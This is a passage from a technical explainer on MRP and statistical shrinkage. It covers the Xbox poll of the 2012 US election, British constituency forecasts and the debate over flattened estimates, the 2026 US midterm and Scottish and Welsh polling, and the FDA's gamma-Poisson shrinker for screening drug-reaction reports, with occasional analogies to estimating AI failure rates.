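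The small national error partly reflects luck. In the 30 largest two-way groups, as listed by Wang and colleagues, the estimates of Obama's support were too high in 20 and too low in six. They were about 3 points too high for both white men and white women, and 7 points too high for white moderates. White voters cast nearly three quarters of the ballots, so the 3-point error alone would have put the national figure about 2 points too high. Something else must have offset most of that error, possibly the use of the 2008 electorate, which was slightly whiter than the 2012 electorate.

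The exit polls are also not a fully independent check, because the cell sizes came from the same series of polls four years earlier. If those polls consistently misjudged how many older women were Democrats, the estimate and the benchmark would share the error. The estimates differed most from the exit polls in small groups such as liberal Republicans, for which neither source is reliable.

### From voting intention to a forecast

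MRP estimated how people would have voted on the day they answered. Wang and colleagues used a separate model to turn that into a forecast, because stated intentions differ from results in known ways. Incumbents tend to do better on election day than in polls, and large early leads tend to shrink. The national version of this second model is

$$y = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2\,|x|\,x + a_3\,t\,x + \text{error},$$

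where $x$ is the polled share of the incumbent party's candidate $t$ days before the election, $y$ is the candidate's share of the vote, and both are measured from 50%. The term with $|x|$ allows a large lead to shrink by more than a small one, and the term with $t$ allows a lead to mean something different early in the campaign. A similar model covers the states and lets their errors move together.

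Wang and colleagues fitted these models to conventional polls from 2000, 2004 and 2008, so the national model drew on many days of polling but only three election results. It widened the uncertainty and changed the predicted winner in North Carolina. On the day before the election, it gave Obama an 88% chance of winning and a median of 312 electoral votes, compared with the 332 he won. The researchers thought the forecast made extreme outcomes too likely, probably because the model did not fully capture how errors in different states are related.

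The errors of 0.6 and 2.5 points come from MRP alone, before this step, so they are evidence of how well MRP corrected the sample. The 88% also depends on how polls behaved in three earlier elections.

### Why the correction worked

The most important variables were probably each person's party and past vote. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) left these out and ran MRP on the same poll with only sex, race, age, education and state. They used the 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the first presidential debate, on 3 October. In the resulting estimates, Obama's support fell by six points in the four days after the debate, and Romney took a small lead. Conventional polls showed much the same drop, and commentators took it for a real change of opinion.

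When the researchers also adjusted for party, ideology and 2008 vote, the drop shrank to between 2 and 3 points and Obama stayed ahead. Most of the apparent swing came from a change in who was answering. For two weeks after a debate that people thought Obama had lost, Democrats were less willing to take the poll. Within a demographic cell, such as white male graduates aged 30 to 44 in California, a larger share of respondents were Republicans after the debate than before. The researchers could detect and correct this selection within cells only because they had recorded respondents' party.

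Evidence from outside the Xbox poll supports this explanation. The research organisation RAND paid a fixed panel for each interview, and about 80% of its members responded each time. Obama's support in that panel never fell below 51%. Polls by the Pew Research Center, which had a response rate under 10%, showed his support falling from 55% to 48%.

Past vote is useful because few people switch parties between elections. Suppose that half of a group voted for Obama in 2008 and half for John McCain, and that 92% of the Obama voters and 6% of the McCain voters now support Obama. His true support is 49%. A sample with four McCain voters for every Obama voter would put it at 23%, but weighting the two groups equally would bring the estimate back to 49%. The *Digest* had asked its respondents how they voted in 1932, and Lohr and Brick calculate that weighting by those answers would have predicted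 a Roosevelt victory, although the estimates would still have been biased. An analyst of failure rates would need an attribute that predicts failure almost as well as past vote predicts current vote, and such attributes are rare.

The size of the poll also mattered. About 7% of the interviews were with women, which amounts to around 50,000 interviews. A poll of 1,500 people with the same skew would include about 105 women, too few to estimate how women's votes vary by state, age or education.

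Those interviews also carried a lot of information because the vote was close to even. The precision of a logistic coefficient depends on $n\,p(1-p)$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $p$ is the rate. At a rate of 50%, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, and at 1% it is 0.0099, so a 1% outcome needs about 25 times as many observations for the same precision on the logit scale. Observing a 1% failure rate 750,148 times would therefore give about the same precision as 30,000 interviews about the 2012 vote. Estimates of a rare failure rate also need a smaller absolute error. A median gap of 2.4 points is small when each candidate has about half the vote, but it is more than twice a 1% failure rate.

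The result also comes from only one election, and a fairly easy one to predict. Obama had won 53.7% of the two-party vote in 2008, so predicting the same share for 2012 would have missed by only 1.7 points. The 51 state contests are not independent tests, because an error in the national level shifts all the state estimates together.

*Non-Representative Surveys* (Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild, 2017) describes a second test, four years later, using a panel of mobile-phone users who saw polls in place of advertisements in their apps. The panel gave 26,000 responses over 11 months, and the paper reports that the estimates were at least as accurate as the polling averages. They consistently had Donald Trump winning one or two of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and he won all three. The researchers released estimates during the campaign, which makes this a fairer test than the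 Xbox study, although they made small changes to the method afterwards.

### What the eight attributes could have missed

The model did not account for whether people owned a games console or looked for a political poll on it. If the people who did both favoured Obama more than others in their cells, MRP would have overestimated his support however many of them answered, and the Xbox data could not have revealed this before the votes came in. Gelman (2016), in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, concedes that there is no way around this problem.

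The accurate national estimate therefore shows that such biases were small, or cancelled out, for this question in 2012, but not that eight attributes are enough in general. *US midterm elections 2026* (2026), by the polling company Focaldata, gives evidence that even adjusting for past vote can leave a serious bias. It divides 2016 Trump voters by their trust in the news media. In 2020, 90% of those with no trust voted for him again, compared with 66% of those with at least moderate trust. Those with no trust are also less likely to answer surveys.

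If a cell of past Trump voters is split evenly between people with no trust in the media and people with at least moderate trust, then by Focaldata's figures 78% of the cell would vote for Trump again. If only 30% of the respondents are from the distrustful half, the poll will show 73%. Even with the right number of past Trump voters, the pollster underestimates Trump's support among them by 5 points. No census records media trust, so the pollster could not easily add it to the cells.

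### Getting the electorate wrong

The cell sizes used to poststratify an election poll must describe an electorate that has not voted yet. Wang and colleagues assumed that the 2012 electorate would look like that of 2008, and it was similar enough. Gelman and colleagues note that Democrats made up between 37% and 39% of voters in every presidential election from 1984 to 2012, and they say that they did not address turnout. Konitzer and colleagues considered reliance on an old exit poll a weakness and built an electorate for 2016 from census data and a file of 146 million registered voters. They could estimate the error from this step only roughly because they could not separate it well from errors in people's answers.

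The US midterm elections of November 2026 show how large this kind of error can be. The polls were mostly conventional, weighting individual responses and then using a likely-voter model to decide whose answers count, but MRP needs the same information about who will vote. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that national polls in the last three weeks put the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the House vote, which they were on track to win by about 14. Across all races, the polling averages understated the Democrats by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 in either direction since 1998.

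Morris, who runs a poll of his own, attributes most of the miss to turnout models. His poll weighted all adults to match their recalled votes to the 2024 result, a narrow Trump win over Kamala Harris. Respondents who said they would definitely vote had favoured Harris by 5.2 points in 2024. A large survey of actual voters found that the 2026 electorate had favoured her by about 5 points, so the poll had reached the right mix of respondents. Pollsters' likely-voter models then gave the wrong mix, and those that relied most on people's voting history seem to have done worst. In *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, Morris and Nir (2026) point to a surge of new and infrequent voters, whom such models tend to discount. Ten years earlier, Pew Research Center (2016) had expected errors about the electorate to be worst where pollsters lacked official records of past voting.

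The table uses Morris's figures to estimate how much the mix of voters matters. It applies the vote margins from the survey of actual voters to two electorates, one that favoured Trump by 1.5 points in 2024 and one that favoured Harris by 5. The 10% share for people who did not vote in 2024 is an assumption.

| Vote in 2024 | Democratic lead in 2026, in points | Share of an electorate like 2024's | Share of the more Democratic electorate |
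| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harris | +95 | 44.25% | 47.5% |
| Trump | −84 | 45.75% | 42.5% |
| Did not vote | +46 | 10% | 10% |
| **Democratic lead overall** | | **+8.2** | **+14.0** |

Each group's vote split is the same in both columns, yet the overall lead differs by nearly 6 points. Changing the assumed 10% shifts both totals but barely changes the gap between them. An analyst who followed the Xbox study and took the cell sizes from the last presidential election would have made roughly this error, even with a perfect estimate for every cell.

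Morris's test would not detect a shortage of Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats, because it counts people by their 2024 vote, so he also compared the rate of switching. In his final poll, 9% of Trump voters who said they would definitely vote supported the Democrats, compared with 7% among actual voters. Switchers were therefore not missing from his sample. This is good evidence about that poll, whose final estimate was a 12-point lead, but weaker evidence about the others.

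Some of the error may come from people misreporting their past vote. Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, find that some people who voted for Trump in 2024 no longer say so. A pollster who weights by recalled vote then counts too few Trump voters in the sample and gives more weight to those who still report voting for him, who are also his more loyal supporters. Nuttycombe and Foley estimate the effect at 1 to 2 points. Neal Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, reports that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by party or past vote, largely to avoid underestimating Trump again. The Xbox study could have had the same problem, because its respondents recalled their 2008 vote four years later, while the exit poll had recorded it on election day.

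At least one of the 2026 estimates appears to have come from MRP. The broadcaster CBS News and the polling company YouGov publish a model of House seats, which YouGov (2018) described as MRP across all 435 districts. Nine days before the election, the model estimated that Democrats would win 229 seats, according to *CBS Model Puts Democrats at 229 House Seats in 2026 Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026). *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reports that they won, or were projected to win, 255 to 260. A late shift in opinion could account for some of that gap, and a small error in the national vote can change the predicted winner in many close districts.

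## British constituency polls and the flattening of extremes

Britain elects its House of Commons from 650 constituencies, and officials publish every candidate's vote total in each one. A pollster who estimates all the constituencies with MRP can therefore check each estimate against the true value after the election, including the estimates for the most unusual places. A constituency is a group of cells, because pollsters also divide its residents by attributes such as age and past vote. But it usually has so few respondents that its estimate depends heavily on the model.

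These checks have repeatedly found attenuation, meaning that the estimates vary less between constituencies than the election results do. Parties do better than forecast in their strongholds and worse where they are weak.

### YouGov's 2017 model

Polling 1,000 people in every constituency would take 650,000 interviews. For the June 2017 general election, YouGov used 55,707 responses from its online panel, about 88 for each of the 632 constituencies in England, Scotland and Wales. Lauderdale, Bailey and colleagues built the model with YouGov and describe it in *Model-Based Pre-Election Polling for National and Sub-National Outcomes* (2017).

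The researchers began with a file showing how many people of each type lived in each constituency, using basic demographics from a government survey. They added people's probable votes in the 2015 election and the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, then adjusted the file to match known totals. One model estimated the probability that each type of person would vote, and another estimated the probability that a voter of that type would choose each party. To forecast the result in each constituency, they multiplied the number of people of each type by these two probabilities and added up the results across types.

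The vote model used data about people and their constituencies, including each constituency's previous result, population density and unemployment. It also let the effect of a person's past vote depend on how strong each party had been locally. Without that interaction, a party's local strength would have had the same effect on the logit scale for its own past voters as for everyone else.

The final forecast was 302 Conservative seats. The party won 317 and lost its majority, an outcome that no other published seat forecast had indicated. The model also picked the right winner in 92.9% of constituencies, though most constituencies are safe for one party, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. Uniform swing, a much simpler method, adds the change in a party's national vote share to its previous share in every constituency. Even with the true changes for England, Scotland and Wales,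 which no forecaster could have known, it would have got 91.8% right, or seven fewer constituencies.

The model's successes included Canterbury, which Labour took after decades of Conservative control. In Prospect's *A recent poll predicted a 468 seat Labour landslide*, the veteran pollster Peter Kellner explains that YouGov had found a sharp swing to Labour among students, and Canterbury has many of them. The model could therefore borrow evidence about Canterbury from students in other university towns, as it was designed to do.

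YouGov repeated the exercise in 2019 with 105,612 respondents. According to Lauderdale's slides, *MRP*, it got 93.5% of winners right, compared with 92.6% for uniform swing. It forecast 339 Conservative seats and the party won 365, a larger error than in 2017. YouGov omits 2019 from its public list of elections it has "correctly called", although it picked slightly more individual winners that year than in 2017.

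### Measuring the flattening

Lauderdale and colleagues regressed constituency forecasts of the Conservative lead over Labour in 2017 on the results and found a slope of 0.80. At that slope, a constituency where the lead was 50 points above average had a forecast lead only about 40 points above average. Similar models gave slopes of 0.79 for US states in the 2016 presidential election and 0.75 for British local authorities in the 2016 referendum.

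Part of this flattening is unavoidable. A forecaster with incomplete information should keep estimates closer to the average than the true values are, for the same reason that partial pooling beats direct estimates. If the estimates make the best use of the available information, the slope equals the square of the correlation between estimates and results. The correlation in the referendum was 0.92, which implies a slope of about 0.85. The actual slope was 0.75, so the estimates were flatter than necessary. An area estimated at 10 points above the average was typically about 11 points above it.

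Lauderdale and colleagues suspect that shrinkage in the multilevel model caused some of the excess. They also suspect that people in politically extreme places vote differently from people elsewhere with the same recorded attributes. They included the interaction between past vote and local party strength to try to capture this difference, and they think it reduced the attenuation without removing it.

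The model's intervals were also too narrow. Its 95% intervals for the Conservative lead over Labour contained the result in 86% of constituencies. Its 95% intervals for the UK Independence Party's vote, which collapsed in 2017, contained the result in 48%.

Attenuation caused YouGov to miscall few seats, because the largest errors tend to fall in safe ones. If a party expected to win by 40 points wins by 50, the forecast winner is still correct. Attenuation is a bigger problem for an analyst looking for cells with dangerously high failure rates, who needs to know how high the extreme values are.

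### The dispute over proportional swing

In spring 2024, a few months before the next general election, YouGov and another polling company, Survation, published MRP estimates from almost the same dates. Survation put Labour's national lead at 19 points and YouGov at 17, but Survation's estimates implied a Labour majority of 286 seats, compared with roughly 156 for YouGov's.

In *MRP vs MRP* (The Week in Polls, 2024), Mark Pack traced much of the gap between Survation and YouGov to the extreme constituencies. Both companies estimated that the Conservative vote had fallen by an average of 18 points. In the 37 constituencies where the party had won less than 15% in 2019, Survation estimated a rise of 0.1 points and YouGov a fall of 1.8. Survation also showed the Liberal Democrats losing 17 or 18 points in Bath, Twickenham and St Albans, three of their strongest seats, although their national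 vote was roughly steady. Pack, who acknowledges an interest in that party's fortunes, found this hard to believe.

Kellner thought Survation's method was flawed. It projected that Labour would lose ground to the Conservatives in ten of its safest seats, including that of its leader, Keir Starmer, during a national swing to Labour of 15.5 points. He objected more generally that MRP projects declining parties to lose most where they are strongest, whereas British parties had usually lost about the same number of points everywhere.

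*Breaking the swingometer* (Fisher and Dibden, 2024) explains why MRP produces this pattern. Past vote predicts current vote so well that the model largely consists of estimates of how each party's former voters will vote now. Polls at the time showed the Conservatives falling from 45% to 21%, which would leave them with about 47% of their previous share. If 47% of former Conservatives stay loyal in every constituency and few other voters join them, the party keeps about 47% of its previous share everywhere. The table compares this proportional swing with a uniform fall of 24 points.

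| Conservative share in 2019 | Forecast with uniform swing | Forecast with proportional swing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 36% | 28% |
| 45% | 21% | 21% |
| 30% | 6% | 14% |
| 15% | Below zero | 7% |

Proportional swing narrows the differences between constituencies, just as attenuation does. A pollster who saw flat estimates before the election could not easily tell whether the model had flattened them or the party's support had become more even.

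Past elections did not settle the question. Fisher and Dibden found that the Conservative losses of 1997 were mostly uniform and that Labour's losses in Scotland in 2015 were broadly proportional. In Canada in 1993, the Progressive Conservatives lost even more in their strongest seats than proportional swing would imply. Focaldata's *Bi_Focal #17* (2024) reported that British swings since 1974 had tended to become more proportional as a party's losses grew. It also noted that Survation's estimates of the Conservative decline were flatter than any national result for a major party in that period.

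Chris Hanretty, who worked on Survation's model, replied to Kellner before the election in *Why is the MRP so variable* (2024). He wrote that MRP did imply roughly proportional swing, and that past swings had been closer to uniform, but that this did not mean the model was wrong. Months before an election, many voters have not thought about which party can win locally. The model reflects what they say at the time, and their answers change during the campaign.

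To test this, Hanretty fitted one simple model with 40 coefficients to successive rounds of the British Election Study, a large academic survey. Under uniform swing, each extra point of past Liberal Democrat support in a constituency should be associated with one extra point of current support. In February 2014, more than a year before an election, it was associated with only a third of a point. The figure rose close to elections and nearly reached one during the 2017 campaign. The model was the same throughout, so the change must have come from the respondents.

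Survation's later forecasts fit this explanation. Its estimate of Liberal Democrat seats rose from 22 in the spring to 59 just before the election, while its estimate of the party's national vote share rose only from 10% to 11%. Changes to the model could also have contributed to the higher seat estimate.

### Survation's forecast for 2024

Labour won the July 2024 election by a large margin, but Survation had forecast a much larger one. The figures below come from *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (Hanretty, 2024), written the day after the vote.

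| Party | Forecast seats | 95% interval | Seats won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | 470 | 439 to 500 | 411 |
| Conservative | 68 | 40 to 100 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 59 | 48 to 70 | 71 |
| Reform UK | 15 | 5 to 27 | 4 |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 14 | 7 to 23 | 10 |
| Green | 4 | 1 to 7 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalists) | 3 | 1 to 5 | 4 |

The four largest parties in the table all finished outside their intervals. Survation had put the chance of Labour winning fewer than 418 seats close to zero.

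The model estimated Labour's national vote at 40.7% and the Conservatives' at 22.5%. The actual figures were 34.7% and 24.4%, so the model overstated Labour's lead by about 8 points. Hanretty had to work out how much of the model's error came from getting the national vote shares wrong and how much came from misplacing votes among constituencies.

He measured accuracy by the root mean square error across every party in every constituency, which penalises large misses most. The MRP estimates had an error of 5.55 points, while uniform swing based on the same faulty national shares would have had an error of 7.61. For the Conservatives alone, the error was 4.39 for MRP and 8.15 for uniform swing, so Kellner's preferred rule would have described the Conservative collapse much less accurately. Uniform swing did better for the SNP and Plaid Cymru, whose previous results were already a good guide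 to where they were strong.

Uniform swing also came closer on Labour's total, with 379 seats, because two errors partly offset each other. It understated how efficiently the party turned votes into seats, while the national vote share it used for Labour was too high.

The Survation estimates showed attenuation for several parties. The model underestimated the Conservatives in almost every constituency but overestimated them in a few where they were weakest. It also underestimated the Greens and Reform where they were strong. By contrast, its estimates for Labour were too high on average at every level of support.

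Hanretty then reran the model to match the actual national shares, weighting each respondent by their party's actual share divided by its forecast share. A Labour supporter had a weight of 34.7/40.7, or 0.85, and a Conservative supporter 1.08. The new forecast was about 406 Labour seats, 113 Conservative and 66 Liberal Democrat, all close to the results. The error fell to 5.08 points, compared with 7.07 for uniform swing with the same correction. The attenuation disappeared for the three largest parties.

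Correcting the national level can reduce apparent attenuation because the model works on the logit scale. On that scale, a shift that lowers a party's share from 24.4% to 22.5% would lower a share of 45% by 2.6 points and a share of 10% by only 0.9. A sample with too few Conservatives can therefore produce estimates that are most wrong in Conservative strongholds, even if the model estimates the differences between constituencies well.

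Attenuation remained for Reform and the Greens. Hanretty blames the difficulty of identifying where they were competitive, especially for Reform. Its predecessor, the Brexit Party, had stood aside in many constituencies in 2019, so its results that year were a poor guide to where Reform was strong. The polls of US states showed the same weakness. Without a good cell-level predictor, shrinkage pulls exceptional places towards the average. Reform won four seats, but the corrected model still forecast 18, probably because it spread the party's chances over too many places. For the Greens, the corrected MRP estimates had an error of 4.89 points, compared with 4.18 for uniform swing.

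### Constituencies with causes of their own

Survation's worst estimate was for Blackburn, in northern England, which was off by 20.8 points. Most of the other constituencies at the top of Hanretty's list, such as Leicester South, and Dewsbury and Batley, also had a strong independent candidate.

An independent's popularity in Blackburn has little effect on how people vote anywhere else, so respondents in other constituencies provide no evidence of it. The only evidence comes from the few people interviewed in Blackburn, and partial pooling discounts what they say because it looks so unusual.

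Partial pooling can pull the estimate for a locally popular candidate far below their actual support. Suppose independents and minor candidates usually get about 3% of the vote, with a standard deviation between constituencies of 0.5 on the logit scale, but an independent in one constituency has 30%. The partially pooled estimate is about 16% if 15 of 50 respondents there support the independent, and about 8% if 6 of 20 do. With the same 30% support among respondents, the pollster would need to interview about 190 people in that constituency for the estimate to reach 25%. Better predictors of the usual vote would not help, because the candidate's support is unrelated to them.

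Martin Rosenbaum's *Election prediction models* compared 13 models of the election, including some that combined other companies' polls. All 13 predicted the wrong winner in the same 12 constituencies, among them Blackburn, Leicester South, and Dewsbury and Batley. Agreement between the forecasts did not make them reliable in those constituencies, because every forecaster relied on patterns from elsewhere.

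Some of these errors had causes that extended beyond a single constituency. Rosenbaum notes that the successful independents appealed largely to Muslim voters and suggests that the models gave too little weight to religion, as distinct from ethnicity. In Harrow East, which has a large Hindu population, the Conservatives increased their majority, but 12 of the 13 models, all except YouGov's, had predicted that they would lose. YouGov (2024) concluded in its own review that it would have done better in some key seats if it had separated voters of Indian ethnicity from those of Pakistani or Bangladeshi ethnicity. More detailed cells can capture patterns shared by several constituencies, but not the appeal of a particular candidate.

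A poll can also miss a local effect because of how its questions are worded. Focaldata warned before the election that its model might underestimate independents challenging Labour in diverse constituencies. Its *Review into our performance at the 2024 UK general election* (2025) says this happened, partly because of the wording of its voting question. Focaldata has since added an explicit option for an independent candidate. Similarly, if a test of an AI system has no category for a particular failure, it will miss that failure even in the cell where it occurs.

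North Shropshire had the second-largest error for a different reason. A by-election there had produced a very different result from the 2019 general election, but Survation had built its population data from 2019 votes, so the model made too little use of that local evidence.

### Spreading the estimates back out

YouGov introduced a correction for attenuation called unwinding. According to YouGov (2024), the algorithm estimates from past elections how widely each party's share usually varies between constituencies, then adjusts the MRP estimates to reflect that spread. A simple adjustment of this kind would multiply each constituency's distance from the national average by a fixed number. If a party's results usually have a standard deviation of 12 points and the raw estimates have a standard deviation of 8, that number is 1.5, and an estimate 10 points above the average becomes 15 points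 above it.

This step leaves the constituencies in the same order. It can raise an estimate that is correctly above average but too low. It cannot identify a constituency like Blackburn, which was exceptional but had an ordinary estimate, and it further lowers any estimate that was wrongly below average.

Focaldata (2024) used its own version of the adjustment and published its results with and without it. From the same 36,726 respondents, the unadjusted model gave Labour 476 seats, the Conservatives 68 and the Liberal Democrats 62. The adjustment changed these to 444, 108 and 57, while the national vote shares stayed the same. This brought the Labour and Conservative totals much closer to the election result but moved the Liberal Democrat total further from it.

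YouGov says it called 92% of constituencies correctly, and independent scores are close to that. Peter Inglesby's *Evaluating Predictions for the General Election* (2024) credits it with 573 correct seats, or 90.8%. Rosenbaum found that YouGov got 58 constituencies wrong if its ten predicted ties all counted as errors, and 53 on a more generous count, which would be just under 92% correct. The table combines the forecasts with Inglesby's scores. His error measure gives Survation a lower figure than Hanretty's calculation, so the last column is useful only for comparing the companies.

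| Forecaster | Used unwinding or a similar step | Labour seats | Conservative seats | Winners right | Vote-share error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | Yes | 431 | 102 | 90.8% | 3.2 |
| Focaldata | Yes | 444 | 108 | 87.3% | 4.5 |
| Survation | No | 470 | 68 | 84.2% | 4.8 |
| *Result* | | *411* | *121* | | |

YouGov scored best of all the forecasters on the last two measures. It even picked more winners than the broadcasters' exit poll, which got 87.5% right. But the companies also differed in their samples, turnout models and predictors, so the table does not show how much unwinding helped.

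Hanretty objects that unwinding hides a faulty sample. The samples had too many Labour voters, so the estimates gave the Conservatives too few seats. Unwinding adds Conservative votes in the party's strongholds, which restores many of those seats whether or not attenuation caused the shortfall. The seat total improves, but the sample is still wrong. In its review, YouGov acknowledged that its sample had the wrong balance of loyal and defecting Conservatives and too many people who voted. It also found a late swing away from Labour, which no correction to the sample would have caught.

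The published figures allow a rough test of this objection. In Hanretty's rerun, removing a 7.9-point error in Labour's lead gained the Conservatives about 45 seats, or nearly 6 per point. Focaldata overstated Labour's lead by about 6.5 points, so at that rate correcting its national shares might have added about 37 Conservative seats. That would have raised its raw forecast from 68 seats to about 105 and its unwound forecast from 108 to about 145. The Conservatives won 121. On this estimate, the raw model was somewhat too flat, and the adjustment spread the estimates too far, which happened to offset much of the error in the sample. The calculation assumes that Focaldata's model would have responded to the correction as Survation's did.

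Hanretty also argues that uniform swing did so badly in 2024, even with the right national shares, that moving MRP estimates towards it could hardly improve them. That does not quite follow, because a small step towards a worse forecast can reduce the error if the two forecasts make different mistakes. With errors of 5.08 points for MRP and 7.07 for uniform swing, such a step would help if the correlation between the errors was below 5.08/7.07, or 0.72. The correlation could well be higher, since both methods missed the independents.

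Another problem is that unwinding assumes the next election will have the usual spread. Before the 2024 election, in which the Conservatives lost nearly half their vote, Focaldata admitted that it did not know how proportional the losses would be. In its later review, it called adjustments based mainly on past elections "in some ways arbitrary" and described a replacement that estimates the spread from the survey itself. On 2024 data, the replacement gave a more accurate spread than the raw MRP output for five of the seven main parties, and almost exactly the right one for the Conservatives. Focaldata published this comparison after the result was known, so the next election will be a fairer test.

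An analyst of AI failures would find unwinding even harder, because nobody publishes a complete count of past failures in every cell. The analyst would have to estimate the true spread from the same sparse data that produced the flat estimates.

### Scotland and Wales in 2026

Several companies used MRP to forecast the Scottish and Welsh parliamentary elections of May 2026. Scotland has 73 single-member constituencies and elects further members from regional lists. YouGov (2026) reports that it picked the right winner in 63 of the 73, more than any competitor, with an average error of 2.4 points across parties and constituencies. It overestimated the SNP by four seats and underestimated the Conservatives by five.

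Ballot Box Scotland's *SP26* (2026) notes that the SNP won 57 of the 73 constituencies, so the 63 correct calls are only six more than someone would have got by predicting an SNP win in every seat.

*MRPs* (Kelly, 2026) compares the MRP forecasts with those of websites that apply simple swing calculations to ordinary polls. YouGov's MRP was about as accurate as many of those sites and ranked second or third on most measures. Every other MRP did no better than the least accurate site. Ballot Box Scotland, whose author makes his projections in a spreadsheet, came first on every measure. Kelly helped to found one of the projection sites, so the comparison is not fully independent, but many of the errors Kelly lists are easy to verify. In Strathkelvin and Bearsden, one company predicted a win for the SNP, another for the Liberal Democrats and a third for Reform. The Liberal Democrats won, and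 Reform got 10.4%. Two companies estimated Green votes in constituencies where the party had no candidate.

Kelly thinks the most likely explanation is that Scotland differs too much from England for companies used to English elections to adapt their models easily. Ballot Box Scotland's author had heard that one company treated Scotland broadly as if it were England. If so, its Scottish estimates drew on English cells, where the parties and the reasons for voting are different, and a bigger sample of English respondents would only have made the wrong estimates look more precise.

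MRP did better in Wales. YouGov's final forecast (2026) gave Plaid Cymru 43 seats and Reform 34, and both totals were exactly right, according to Cavendish Consulting's *2026 Senedd Election* (2026). A forecast by More in Common had the two parties level on 34. YouGov says it also got the Green and Liberal Democrat totals exactly right. Some of this precision was luck, since YouGov underestimated Plaid Cymru's vote by 2 points, according to its review. The new Welsh system also makes local errors less visible, because each of the 16 constituencies elects six members in proportion to the vote. A party can do unusually well in one constituency and gain only one extra seat.

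## Shrinkage in drug-safety and hospital surveillance

Attenuation does more harm in safety surveillance than in election forecasts, because the extreme cells are the ones the analyst is trying to find. Two American systems have used partial pooling to look for them. One screens reports of suspected drug reactions, and the other rates hospitals by how many of their patients die. Neither is full MRP, because neither weights its cells by their share of a target population, and the drug system also has no regression on attributes. But both depend on shrinkage to produce estimates for thousands or millions of sparse cells.

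### Counting reports of drug reactions

Doctors, patients and manufacturers send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports of suspected drug reactions. The reports leave out patients who took a drug without a reaction, so the FDA cannot calculate a reaction rate from them alone. Analysts instead check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. They build a table with a row for each drug and a column for each reaction, and each cell holds the number of reports that mention both.

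*Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), by William DuMouchel, introduced a method for searching such tables that analysts now call the gamma-Poisson shrinker. DuMouchel's example crossed 1,398 drugs with 952 reactions, which gives about 1.3 million cells. Most cells in such a table hold one report or none.

The method starts from the number of reports each cell would hold if drugs and reactions were unrelated. For drug $i$ and reaction $j$, this expected count is

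$$E_{ij} = \frac{N_i\,N_j}{N},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of reports about the drug, $N_j$ the number about the reaction and $N$ the number of all reports. Suppose a database holds a million reports, 500 of which mention liver failure. A widely used drug with 2,000 reports has an expected count of 2,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 1. A rarely used drug with 100 reports has an expected count of 0.05. If 20 reports about the first drug mention liver failure, and one report about the second does, both drugs have 20 times the expected number.

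Chance is very unlikely to produce 20 reports where the expected count is 1, but it easily produces single reports in a big table. If a million cells each have an expected count of 0.05 and no drug causes any of the reactions, about 48,800 cells will still contain at least one report, each with a ratio of 20 or more. The FDA explains in a white paper on data mining that a simple ratio of reporting rates doesn't adjust for small counts or for the number of comparisons. The agency therefore also uses more advanced methods, including a version of DuMouchel's shrinkage method.

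### One report and twenty reports

DuMouchel's model gives each cell a true ratio $\lambda_{ij}$, which is the number of reports the pair would attract in the long run for each one expected. The observed count $n_{ij}$ varies around $\lambda_{ij}E_{ij}$ by chance, following a Poisson distribution. The true ratios themselves follow a mixture of two gamma distributions, which are flexible curves over the positive numbers:

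$$n_{ij} \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_{ij}E_{ij}), \qquad \lambda_{ij} \sim P\,\text{Gamma}(\alpha_1,\beta_1) + (1-P)\,\text{Gamma}(\alpha_2,\beta_2).$$

One component can describe the many pairs with ratios near 1, and the other can describe the few with much higher ratios. The analyst estimates $P$ and the four other parameters from the whole table, so all the cells help determine how common high ratios are. A component with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ has a mean of $\alpha/\beta$. For a cell with $n$ reports and an expected count of $E$, that mean becomes $(\alpha+n)/(\beta+E)$, as if the analyst had already seen $\alpha$ reports where $\beta$ were expected. Bayes' theorem also gives more weight to the component under which the observed count was more likely.

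Suppose 90% of pairs are ordinary, with an average ratio of 1 ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 2$), and 10% are exceptional, with an average ratio of 5 ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$). If the expected count is 0.05, an ordinary pair has a 4.6% chance of exactly one report and an exceptional pair has a 16% chance. Weighting these chances by 90% and 10% gives 0.042 and 0.016, so a pair with one report has a 28% chance of being exceptional. Its ratio is probably around 1.5 if it is ordinary and around 8 if it is exceptional. The usual summary, a geometric mean over both possibilities, is 1.9.

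An ordinary pair would almost never have 20 reports where the expected count is 1. The model therefore gives the drug with 20 reports a probability near 1 of being exceptional, and its ratio shrinks only from 20 to 17.1. With the ordinary component alone, the estimate would be (2 + 20)/(2 + 1) = 7.3.

Analysts usually flag a pair using a lower bound on its true ratio, not the estimate itself. The true ratio has a 95% probability of exceeding this bound, and a common rule flags the pair when the bound reaches 2. This is the same as requiring an exceedance probability of at least 95% for a limit of 2. The exceedance probability is the chance, given the data and the model, that a cell's true rate or ratio is above a stated limit.

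The table shows the rarely used drug as its reports accumulate, always at 20 times the expected number. The last row also applies to the widely used drug, because the calculation depends only on the observed and expected counts.

| Reports | Expected count | Shrunken ratio | Lower bound | Probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 73% |
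| 3 | 0.15 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 10.1 | 2.8 | 98% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 17.1 | 11.7 | over 99% |

In the million harmless cells described above, the same rule would flag only the roughly 20 cells with three or more reports, whereas a rule that flagged every raw ratio above 2 would flag 48,800. Shrinkage makes the search practical because an agency could investigate 20 false alarms but not 48,800.

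### What the threshold delays

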